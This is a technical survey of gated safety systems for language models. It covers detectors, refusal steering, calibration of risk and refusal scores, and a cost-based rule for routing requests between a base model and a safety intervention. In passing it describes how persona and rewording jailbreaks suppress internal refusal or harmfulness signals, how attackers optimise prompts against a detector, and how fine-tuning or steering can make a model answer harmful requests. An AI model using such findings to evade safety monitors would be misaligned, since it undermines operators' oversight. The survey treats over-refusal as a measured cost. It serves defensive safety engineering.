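# Routing between a base model and a safety intervention with risk and refusal scores

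## What a gated safety system is

A gated safety system is a language-model application that has two ways of responding to a request and a gate that chooses between them. By default, the request goes to the base model, which is the language model with no safety intervention applied. A safety intervention replaces or adds to the base model's answer. For example, the system might return a stock refusal, alter the model's internal computation, or send the request to a different model. The gate consists of a detector, a threshold and a switch. The detector, usually a small classifier, scores each request, and the switch turns on the intervention only when the score crosses the threshold.

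People build gated safety systems because language models trained to refuse harmful requests still make two kinds of mistakes. They sometimes explain how to commit a crime, and they sometimes refuse an innocent question because it contains an alarming word. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How do I blow up a balloon?" Making a model more cautious on every request reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. A gate is meant to apply the extra caution only to requests that call for it.

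### The path of one request

Take two requests that Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use as illustrations. One asks for two countries that use the euro. The other asks for a story that romanticises suicide. When either arrives, the detector computes a risk score, written r: the estimated probability that the request is harmful and that the system should not fulfil it. Suppose the euro question scores 0.02 and the suicide story 0.94 (invented numbers), and the operator has set the threshold θ at 0.5. Then:

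- if r < θ, the base model answers, and the user gets exactly what they would have got with no gate at all;
- if r ≥ θ, the intervention produces or modifies the response.

Some systems score a request's safety instead of its risk. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a request is safe. If that probability is above a threshold, the request goes to the unchanged model. Otherwise, the system adds a trained safety prompt. Raising the threshold sends more requests through the safety branch, which generally makes the system safer but may make it less useful.

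### Why designers do not leave the intervention on

Much of the case against a permanent intervention comes from work on activation steering. As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can compare the hidden states that go with refusals and those that go with compliant answers, extract the direction that separates them, and add it back in while the model runs:

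h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at some layer, v the refusal vector and α a strength that the experimenter picks. Adding the vector makes the model refuse regardless of the request. When Lee and colleagues steered a small Qwen model this way, it declined to name two countries that use the euro. Across their test models, refusals rose on both harmless and harmful prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaSteer* that this kind of steering also degrades performance on ordinary tasks.

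A safety intervention can make a model answer harmful requests as well as refuse harmless ones. Chang and colleagues show a model that correctly declined to explain how to rob a casino, but gave a step-by-step guide after an activation-based intervention. Intervening on every request puts at risk all the requests the base model already handles well, which are most of the requests in ordinary traffic.

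The remedy that Lee and colleagues proposed, conditional activation steering or CAST, appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 and is where the current line of selective steering methods starts. It adds a condition vector c, which they extracted by contrasting 4,050 harmful prompts with harmless ones. At a chosen layer the method projects h onto c, takes the cosine similarity between h and its projection, and passes the result through a step function f that returns 1 or 0:

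h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

When f is 0, the refusal vector drops out of the sum and the model runs as usual. A grid search selects the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. For Hermes 2 Pro, the selected rule was to steer whenever the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. This similarity is not a probability, and on this model a lower value indicated a more harmful prompt, so CAST's raw score needs converting before it can be read as r. The gate still worked on the paper's own test set, where Hermes 2 Pro's refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 harmless ones.

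Other groups have reported worse results with CAST. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the gate opened on school mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite problem in reducing toxic text: a strict detector left steering off for most inputs, and a larger α could not help on those inputs. Both papers propose rival methods, so they may overstate these problems. Still, anyone using this design has to worry about the gate opening too often or too rarely.

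Most later methods kept the switch and changed either the signal that feeds it or the intervention it turns on. Sheng and colleagues instead replaced the threshold with a learned matrix that maps the hidden state of a benign prompt to a vector close to zero and that of a malicious prompt to the refusal vector. The same operation runs on every request and, if the training has worked, has almost no effect on benign ones.

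### Kinds of intervention

The switch can turn on quite different things:

- A fixed refusal: Chang and colleagues discard the model's answer and return a stock sentence.
- Activation steering: CAST adds the refusal vector to the hidden states.
- An adapter, a small set of extra weights: SafeSwitch, from Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, adds a "refusal head" to the model's output layer.
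- A safety prompt: Chen and colleagues append trained prompt embeddings that match the type of risk.
- Regeneration: when a refusal looks needless, Chang and colleagues have the same model try again with a guidance prompt.
- Another model: Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a different Claude model.

A fixed refusal cannot fail to refuse, while the other interventions all depend on what a model then generates. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared its detector-triggered steering with a simple rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires, and found that steering only matched the rule at blocking attacks.

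A softer intervention can produce a better response. Kwon and colleagues steer the model first toward refusal and then, as the text proceeds, toward a constructive alternative. On the AdvBench set of harmful requests, this raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that both refused and offered an alternative from 12.9% to 79.0%. But across four harmful benchmarks, 18.0% of the alternatives contained unsafe material, compared with 8.6% for the unsteered model, which offered alternatives far less often. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off with prompts. On a Mistral model, one general safety prompt reached a safety rate of 91.5% and a helpfulness score of 5.3, while prompts specific to the type of risk reached only 71.0% for safety but 7.4 for helpfulness. They ended up combining the two kinds of prompt.

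### Where the detector can read

Checking the text of the prompt takes the least compute. Chang and colleagues first use hand-written patterns that assign a risk score of 0.05 to clearly benign phrasings and 0.95 to clearly harmful ones, then use a learned classifier if no pattern matches. A separate guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can also classify the prompt.

Most of the newer research detectors use the base model's hidden states, which already encode much about what the request means and take almost no extra compute to inspect. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector computes a single dot product per prompt. The gated version of *REINS* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into more interpretable features. Its detector averages those features over the prompt's tokens and compares the average with a pattern typical of harmful prompts.

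Hidden states also contain information about what the model is inclined to do, so a designer has to be clear about which signal the gate uses. Kwon and colleagues measure how far the state at the last prompt token points in the refusal direction, averaged over all layers, and intervene when the average is positive. Their method therefore intervenes mainly when the model is already inclined to refuse. This suits their aim of improving the wording of refusals, and Llama-3.1's refusal rate on harmful requests stays about the same. The same signal would be a poor choice for a system meant to catch harmful requests that the base model doesn't refuse.

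A detector can also wait for a draft answer. Chang and colleagues let the base model finish, check whether the draft is a refusal, and then compare the result with the risk score from the prompt. The system doesn't have to predict the base model's behaviour because it already has the draft. The drawback is delay, since the user can't see any text until the check is over.

The last possibility is to score every token as it is generated, which in principle catches an answer that turns harmful halfway. Bosco and Srinivasan instead decide once per prompt and keep the intervention on or off for the whole response. Tokens that follow a flagged prompt tend to score as harmful too, so a per-token gate keeps triggering the intervention and pushes the response toward refusal. Lee and colleagues describe a condition that either the prompt or the generated text could trigger, but *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which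 reruns CAST with the official code, checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt and reports that Lee and colleagues did the same.

### Detector errors and system errors

A false negative is a harmful request that the detector does not flag, and a false positive is a benign request that it does. Both are errors of the detector alone, so one can count them without generating any answers.

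Two other rates describe the whole system, which is what users interact with. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the system refuses. Chang and colleagues measure over-refusal on the final response, after any intervention. They use benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, so an over-refusal rate of 10% does not mean that one in ten ordinary users gets a refusal.

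A detector error does not always lead to a harmful answer or a needless refusal. After a false negative, the harmful request goes to the base model, which may well refuse it. After a false positive, the model may still answer the benign request, because the intervention may be too weak to stop it or may be a safety prompt that still allows a sensible answer.

A small experiment in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) shows that a detector's false positives can differ in number from the whole system's over-refusals. The detector triggers a fixed steering intervention, and the test uses 100 hazardous requests and 100 benign ones built on matching templates. In one configuration, the detector flagged 8 benign requests, and all 8 became new refusals. The model had already refused one benign request without the intervention, so the system over-refused 9 in total. In the other configuration, the detector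 flagged 1 benign request and the system refused none. The paper calls this a proof of concept and judges each response by its next token alone, so the percentages mean little beyond the experiment.

The same gap shows up with harmful prompts. When Bosco and Srinivasan let an attacker optimise prompts against their gate on the Falcon-Mamba model, the detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts, a false negative rate of zero. Attack success was still 1.0%, because the intervention does not always work. Without the defence, it was 15.0%, so most of the prompts the detector flagged would not have produced a harmful answer anyway.

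Whether an intervention is needed thus depends on both the request and what the base model would do with it. The refusal rates that Lee and colleagues report for OLMo SFT, an unsteered model, give approximate numbers for all four cells.

| | Base model refuses | Base model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (450) | Already safe; there is no harm left to prevent. About 239 requests. | Harmful answer; here an intervention prevents harm. About 211 requests. |
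| Benign request (500) | Needless refusal; a forced refusal changes nothing, though regeneration might help. About 26 requests. | Useful answer; an intervention can only spoil it. About 474 requests. |

A perfect risk detector would give every harmful request a score of 1 and every benign request a score of 0, but these scores would not show whether the base model would refuse a request unaided. On OLMo SFT, the detector would flag all 450 harmful requests, and the intervention would make a difference to fewer than half of them. Hermes 2 Pro refuses only 19.3% of the same prompts unaided, so the intervention would make a difference to about 363 of them, or four in five. Switching from OLMo SFT to Hermes 2 Pro nearly doubles the number of requests that need the intervention but leaves the risk scores unchanged, because they depend only on the request.

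When the intervention is a fixed refusal, applying it to a plainly harmful request that the base model would have refused anyway makes little difference. Whether the base model would have refused matters more near the threshold. An operator who lowers θ to catch more borderline requests will also flag more benign ones, and the only benefit is stopping the harmful requests that the base model would have answered. If the base model already refuses nearly all the borderline cases, lowering θ adds needless refusals and almost no safety. The base model's behavior also matters for any intervention that can spoil a correct refusal, as happened with the casino.

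In Chang and colleagues' rule, a high risk score matters only if the base model has answered, and a low one only if it has refused. They can apply this rule directly because they already have the model's draft. A gate that must decide before the base model has written anything must instead rely on an estimate of the probability, written s_B, that the model will respond safely if the request is harmful.

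## The risk score, the safe-refusal probability and their calibration

A gate that acts before the base model writes anything needs the risk score r and two safe-refusal probabilities, s_B for the base model and s_I for the intervention.

Papers use the word "refusal" for all of these, although each needs different training labels.

| What the score estimates | Symbol | Where the labels come from |
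|---|---|---|
| Whether the system should refuse the request | r | A person or a judge model reads the prompt and applies a content policy |
| Whether the base model responds safely to a harmful request | s_B | Someone runs the base model on harmful prompts and judges the answers |
| Whether the intervention responds safely to a harmful request | s_I | Someone runs the intervention on harmful prompts and judges the answers |

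*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists harmless questions that Llama 3 refuses, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" A detector trained on prompt labels should give this question a low score, while one trained to predict Llama 3's refusals should correctly give it a high score. Using the second detector's output as r would therefore switch on the intervention for questions that the model already refuses needlessly.

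A predicted refusal rate isn't the same as s_B either, because s_B assumes that the request is harmful. If refusing is the only safe response to a harmful request, then

P(base model refuses) = r·s_B + (1 − r)·o_B

where o_B is the probability that the base model refuses the request if it is benign. Take a request with r = 0.3, s_B = 0.95 and o_B = 0.6 (invented numbers). The model refuses it with probability 0.285 + 0.42, or about 0.7, even though it is probably benign. Knowing only the 0.7, nobody could work out s_B.

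If the intervention is a fixed refusal, s_I is 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. The operator has to measure s_I for steering, an adapter or another model, and measure it again after changing the steering strength or the prompt.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Many detectors read the base model's hidden states, so it matters whether those states hold one safety signal or two. Zhao and colleagues studied this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction. Deleting those tokens cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates by 15 to 17 percentage points. Some of the refusal evidently forms only after the instruction ends.

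The researchers then compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the states of harmful requests that the model had refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it had answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had wrongly refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model had refused or answered them.

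The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, measured at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless requests can make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, at each direction's best layer, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction was much weaker than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harmfulness signal is sometimes not enough to trigger a refusal. If they are right, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer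 it, which corresponds to a high r and a low s_B.

Since both directions can cause refusals, the steering results don't prove that they carry different information. To test this, the researchers appended a question to each request, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The two interventions were not quite equivalent, because the refusal direction had almost no effect when applied to the instruction alone, so the researchers applied it to every input token. They also had to word the question differently for different models. Still, the results are good evidence that the refusal direction represents something closer to declining a request than to judging it dangerous.

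*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in five model families and extended the analysis to models of about 70 billion parameters. The separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, so reading both at layer 12 would give much the same signal twice. In the late layers, a jailbreak that gives the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal active, while one that rewords the request did the reverse.

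Fine-tuning can also lower s_B while leaving r almost unchanged. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. An operator who updates the base model therefore has to estimate s_B again, even if the detector for r still works.

However, a harmfulness signal does not always make a good r. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. With Qwen2, it caught 75.0% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, against 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. On the sexual content in OpenAI's moderation dataset, it caught only 21.5%, against Llama Guard's 92.4%. Adding a few examples from the same domain raised the detector's rate to 94.1%. This is probably because harmfulness directions differ between kinds of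 harm far more than refusal directions do. The labels for r therefore need to include every kind of harm that the gate is supposed to catch.

### How well models predict their own refusals

An operator could try to estimate the base model's behaviour by asking the model to predict it. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, on ten sensitive topics and at five levels of harm. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, with a confidence from 1 to 5, and then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The table uses expected calibration error (ECE), roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

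| Model | Correct predictions | ECE | Correct at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes top-confidence predictions in 85% of cases, so a gate could use them for most requests. Filtering Llama's predictions by confidence would lower accuracy, because its most confident predictions are less accurate than its predictions overall.

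The overall figures make every model look better than it is, because many of the requests are easy to predict. Models refused only 0.3% of the "borderline" requests but 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted 9.0% of the borderline group and 20.7% of the likely harmful group. s_B is also most useful to a gate on likely harmful requests, because whether the base model refuses them is both important and uncertain. Gondil names weapons as the hardest topic for every model, with accuracies of 85.6% to 91.9%, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). GPT-5.2 made four fifths of its errors at top confidence.

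Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times, and made the opposite mistake only 3 times. This pattern is dangerous for a gate because it makes s_B too high, and the system then leaves harmful requests to a base model that answers them. Gondil, however, describes it as conservative. GPT-5.2's errors split more evenly, 45 to 55.

All these numbers depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, where the model declines one thing and offers another, as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, lowering GPT-5.2's to 56.8%, but barely changed Llama's. Neither definition is equivalent to a safe response, since a partial refusal can still contain harmful material. To estimate s_B, a judge should check the answers for harm as well as refusal.

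### Labels from prompts and labels from sampled answers

Gondil's protocol collects one response per wording of a request. Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so a model may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next. A single response therefore gives a label of 0 or 1 for a quantity that is a probability.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate that probability by sampling. They let a model write the first few tokens of an answer, generate 16 continuations from that point, and have a judge model mark each complete answer as safe or unsafe. The label is the unsafe share:

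C = (number of unsafe answers) / 16

If 5 of the 16 are unsafe, C is about 0.31. A separate model is then trained to predict C from the probabilities the base model gave to its candidate tokens at each step. This model doesn't need the base model's hidden states, so it can work with base models of different architectures.

Huang and colleagues call C a safety risk, but it differs from r. A bomb-making request that the model always refuses has r near 1 and C near 0. For a harmful request, C is 1 − s_B, updated for the opening the model has already written. The predictor was trained only on harmful prompts, which is consistent with this reading. The gate can use prompt labels to judge whether a harmful answer would matter and sampled labels to estimate how likely one is.

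On Qwen3-8B with prompts from the PKU safety dataset, ProbGuard's predictions had an ECE of 0.0249, compared with 0.0979 for the best competing detector. The comparison favours ProbGuard because the researchers trained it to predict C, whereas a guard model such as Llama Guard learned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The test values of C also came from the same sampling procedure as the training values, and they are not perfectly accurate. Measured against the dataset's own labels, the judge passed 5.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 5.8% of safe ones. At the 5.8% rate, the judge would on average mark about one of the 16 answers as unsafe for a prompt that never produces an unsafe answer.

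Sixteen samples are also too few to reveal rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, the chance that 16 samples contain none is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Huang and colleagues compared their labels with ones from 128 samples, and 3.6% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions changed. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) took prompts whose most likely opening led to no observed harmful continuation and searched the 100 most likely openings for high-risk ones. It found them for 53.1% of such prompts on Gemma 3 and 34.5% on Qwen 3.8. Some of those openings may be very improbable, so these figures are not failure rates, but they show how much a label based on one answer can miss.

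### Measuring and repairing calibration

A score is calibrated if, among requests scored 0.3, about 30% turn out to be harmful. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error groups the scores into bins, usually ten, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of harmful requests there:

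ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |mean score in bin b − harmful share in bin b|

Lower is better for both. Many papers calculate ECE on confidence, the probability of the label the detector chose, instead of on the risk score. This can hide errors that matter to a gate. Suppose half of the requests score 0.9 and 80% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.1 and none are harmful. The detector is 90% confident in every label and correct 90% of the time, so ECE on confidence is 0, even though each risk score is 0.1 higher than the actual rate of harmful requests.

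Repairing calibration usually means fitting a simple curve to labelled examples that the detector has not seen. Let z be the detector's raw output on the log-odds scale, so that the uncorrected score is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two commonest corrections are:

- temperature scaling: r = σ(z/T)
- Platt scaling: r = σ(az + b)

Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature T, and a T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. Platt scaling fits two numbers, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

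In an example with 20 requests, ten have z = 3, which gives an uncorrected score of 0.953, and 7 of them are harmful. The other ten have z = −3, which gives a score of 0.047, and 3 of them are harmful. The detector is far too confident, with an ECE of 0.253 and a Brier score of 0.274. Setting T = 3.54 changes the two scores to 0.7 and 0.3, which match the observed shares of harmful requests. ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21. If only 1 of the ten low-scoring requests had been harmful, no single T would fit both groups, because the two scores would always add up to 1. Platt scaling with a = 0.507 and b = −0.675 would give the correct scores of 0.7 and 0.1.

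Overconfidence of this kind is common. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose open models classify about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and applying them cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

*UniGuard* (2026) notes that temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. That holds when the threshold is 0.5, but a gate with θ = 0.9 would flag the first ten requests in the example before the correction, when they score 0.953, and none of them afterwards, when they score 0.7. Recalibrating a detector without revisiting its threshold can therefore stop the gate from flagging whole groups of requests. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting separate allow and refuse thresholds from the ranking of their probe's scores on each base model.

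Which correction works best depends on the data. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) used only 60 examples to calibrate a risk score for the action plans of tool-using AI agents. They compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and so can follow a more irregular pattern. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041), but they chose Platt scaling because it had the lower ECE (0.013) and was less likely to overfit so few examples. The benchmark is synthetic and built from nine templates, so the score may well be less accurate on real plans.

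*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested dedicated guard models and found that temperature scaling helped more when they classified responses. For prompts, which are the source of r, contextual calibration usually did better. This method runs the guard on an empty input such as "N/A", measures its bias toward either label, and corrects for that bias. The correction has much the same effect as Platt's b and needs no labelled data.

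### Calibration and separation

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful detector. On a set where half of the requests are harmful, a detector that gives every request a score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The corrected detector in the 20-request example is also perfectly calibrated, yet it misclassifies 6 of the 20 requests at a threshold of 0.5.

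In Hu's main ranking of five models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, 0.168, and missed only 7.5%, though it flagged 27% of the benign items, compared with OLMo's 10%. Fitting one parameter could remove most of Gemma's calibration error. OLMo orders the items poorly, and neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling with a positive a can change that order.

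A detector can also rank requests well but be poorly calibrated. One that scores every harmful request 0.98 and every benign one 0.80 ranks them perfectly, but on balanced data its ECE is 0.41, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag everything. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report a milder case. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe examples better than their own LLaDA-Guard, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.06 out of 100 against 92.66, but its ECE was worse, at 0.1384 against 0.0875. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard did better. On the ToxicChat dataset, its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 77.55, against 68.87 for Qwen3Guard. An operator with labelled data could recover much of that loss by moving Qwen3Guard's threshold.

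The same model can even produce two scores for the same item, one better calibrated and the other better at ranking. Hu had six models state their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, and also read the probability that each gave to its chosen label. For all six, the stated confidence was better calibrated, but the label probability was better at picking out the items that the model had got wrong. A gate that only compares r with a tuned threshold can use the score that ranks better. A rule that multiplies r by s_B also needs both numbers to be well calibrated, because it uses their actual values.

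### When harmful requests are rarer than in the calibration data

Half of the requests in Hu's benchmark are harmful, as in many of the datasets researchers use to fit detectors. Harmful requests make up a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, so a score calibrated on balanced data will be much too high there.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of harmful requests in the calibration data and x whatever the detector observes about a request. The odds that the request is harmful are

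r/(1 − r) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] × [π/(1 − π)]

The first bracket measures how much more typical x is of harmful requests than of benign ones. If harmful requests become rarer but look the same as before, and benign requests do too, this bracket doesn't change. Only the prior odds, π/(1 − π), need replacing. With π′ for the new share and r′ for the corrected score,

r′/(1 − r′) = r/(1 − r) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

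A risk score of 0.9, calibrated on data in which half the requests are harmful, corresponds to a probability of about 0.009 in a service where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. The score's odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. The prior odds fall from 1 to 0.001/0.999 = 1/999, so the corrected odds are 9/999, or about 0.00901, and the corrected probability is 0.00901/1.00901, or about 0.009. More than 99 in 100 requests with that score are therefore benign. A request would need an original score of 0.999 to reach a corrected probability of 0.5.

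On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts ln 999, about 6.9, from every request's value. Platt's b can account for this shift, but a temperature can't. LLaDA-Guard illustrates the correction. It scores a prompt by the difference between how well the text fits the label "unsafe" and how well it fits "safe". This difference estimates the logarithm of the first bracket, and Lek and colleagues convert it to a probability by assuming that the two classes are equally common. An operator who knows the real share of unsafe prompts can add the logarithm of its odds instead.

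Calibration comes before the correction because the formula assumes that r is already calibrated. In the 20-request example, the uncalibrated score of 0.953 has odds of about 20, and the calibrated score of 0.7 has odds of 2.3. After the correction to 1 in 1,000, these become probabilities of about 0.020 and 0.0023, so skipping calibration would overstate the risk more than eightfold.

The assumption that benign and harmful requests each look the same in the benchmark as in real traffic is harder to satisfy. Safety benchmarks often include benign prompts chosen for their alarming wording, such as the question about strangling options, while most real benign requests are not worded that way. A score of 0.9 would then be rarer among real benign requests than among the benchmark's, and the corrected value of 0.009 would be too low. Attackers who reword their requests also change how common a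 given score is among harmful requests. The formula corrects only for how common harmful requests are, so an operator who suspects any other shift needs fresh labels from real traffic.

None of this changes s_B or s_I. Both are conditional on the request being harmful, so they stay the same whether such requests are 1 in 2 or 1 in 1,000. They do change when the kind of harmful request changes, for example when users switch from direct requests to jailbreaks.

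## Combining the two scores into a routing rule

The risk score alone isn't enough to decide when to intervene. Take a request with r = 0.3 that the base model would refuse 95% of the time if it were harmful, and another with r = 0.1 that it would refuse only half the time. The riskier request leads to a harmful answer with probability 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, and the other with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

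Real models show the same gap between risk and behaviour. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some of their layers to save computation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer. In one case, a probe at layer 16 strongly identified the prompt as harmful, but the safety of the answer still depended on whether the model ran or skipped a single later layer.

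### The expected cost of each path

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general recipe for decisions like this one: attach a cost to each kind of mistake and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let C_h be the cost of a harmful answer and C_o the cost of a needless refusal. The two paths then cost, on average:

- base model: r(1 − s_B)C_h + (1 − r)o_B·C_o
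- intervention: r(1 − s_I)C_h + (1 − r)o_I·C_o

The intervention is cheaper when

r(s_I − s_B)C_h > (1 − r)(o_I − o_B)C_o

The left side is the harm that the intervention is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the needless refusals it is expected to add. Solving for r gives the cutoff r*, above which the gate should intervene:

r* = (o_I − o_B)C_o / [(o_I − o_B)C_o + (s_I − s_B)C_h]

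As the base model becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests, s_I − s_B shrinks, which reduces the denominator and raises the cutoff r*. When s_B reaches s_I, r* is 1 and the gate never intervenes.

Suppose a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal (C_h = 20, C_o = 1), with s_I = 0.98, o_I = 0.60 and o_B = 0.05. If s_B = 0.50, the cutoff is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.48 × 20), or about 0.054. The cutoff depends strongly on s_B.

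| s_B | Cutoff on r |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.054 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 0.97 | 0.73 |

Under this rule, the request with r = 0.3 and s_B = 0.95 stays with the base model, and the one with r = 0.1 and s_B = 0.50 gets the intervention. No threshold on r alone could route both requests this way, because it would have to flag the lower score and pass the higher one.

Medical decision theory uses a formula of the same form to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, in which treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a gate, B is (s_I − s_B)C_h and H is (o_I − o_B)C_o.

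Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, which happens when the definition of the disease already includes the event that the treatment is supposed to prevent. A gate's designer can make the same mistake by using a score that predicts harmful answers as r. For example, a request with r = 0.5 and s_B = 0.90 has a risk well above the cutoff of 0.26, so the gate should intervene. The probability of a harmful answer from the base model is only 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Comparing 0.05 with the cutoff would leave the request with the base model, because the base model's refusals would be counted twice, once in the score and once in the cutoff.

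### What the formula assumes

The cutoff works as described only if the intervention is safer than the base model on harmful requests (s_I > s_B) and refuses more benign ones (o_I > o_B). Other combinations lead to different rules:

- If the intervention is no safer and refuses at least as many benign requests, the gate should never use it. The steering that turned a correct refusal into a guide to robbing a casino failed in this way on that request.
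- If it is safer and refuses no more benign requests, the system can leave it on all the time.
- If it is less safe but also refuses fewer benign requests, the inequality flips, and the gate should use it when r is below the cutoff. Asking a model to try again after a needless refusal usually fits this case.

The formula also assumes that r is calibrated for the traffic the gate receives, and that all harmful answers are equally bad. An operator who thinks some subjects are worse than others can set a separate C_h for each. With C_h = 200 instead of 20, the cutoff at s_B = 0.95 falls from 0.48 to 0.084. If the intervention adds computation or delay, the operator can add a fixed penalty k to the numerator of r*. With C_h = 20, a k of 0.05 raises the cutoff from 0.48 to 0.52.

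The example holds o_B at 0.05, but o_B also varies from one request to the next. If the base model would needlessly refuse a benign request anyway, the intervention adds less over-refusal. Raising o_B to 0.50 lowers the cutoff at s_B = 0.95 from 0.48 to 0.14. A cautious model is likely to have a high s_B and a high o_B on the same request, and a single prediction that the model will refuse can't separate them, even though a high s_B raises the cutoff and a high o_B lowers it.

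### A moving cutoff and two fixed ones

A simpler design would choose the two thresholds independently. For example, the gate might intervene when r is at least 0.20 and s_B is below 0.90. With the same costs as before, this rule handles both of the following requests badly.

| Request | Cost with base model | Cost with intervention | Moving cutoff | Fixed cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.10, s_B = 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.58 | Intervene | Base model |
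| r = 0.90, s_B = 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.42 | Intervene | Base model |

Adjusting the fixed cutoffs creates new mistakes. Lowering the cutoff on r to 0.05 would catch the request in the first row, but it would also flag a request with r = 0.10 and s_B = 0.85, for which the base model costs 0.35 and the intervention 0.58. Raising the cutoff on s_B to 0.97 would catch the request in the second row, but it would also flag the request with r = 0.3 and s_B = 0.95, which is better left to the base model. On a plot of r against s_B, two fixed cutoffs enclose a rectangle, while the cost rule's boundary is a curve. Cutoffs linked along such a curve can be called synchronised thresholds, though this is not an established term.

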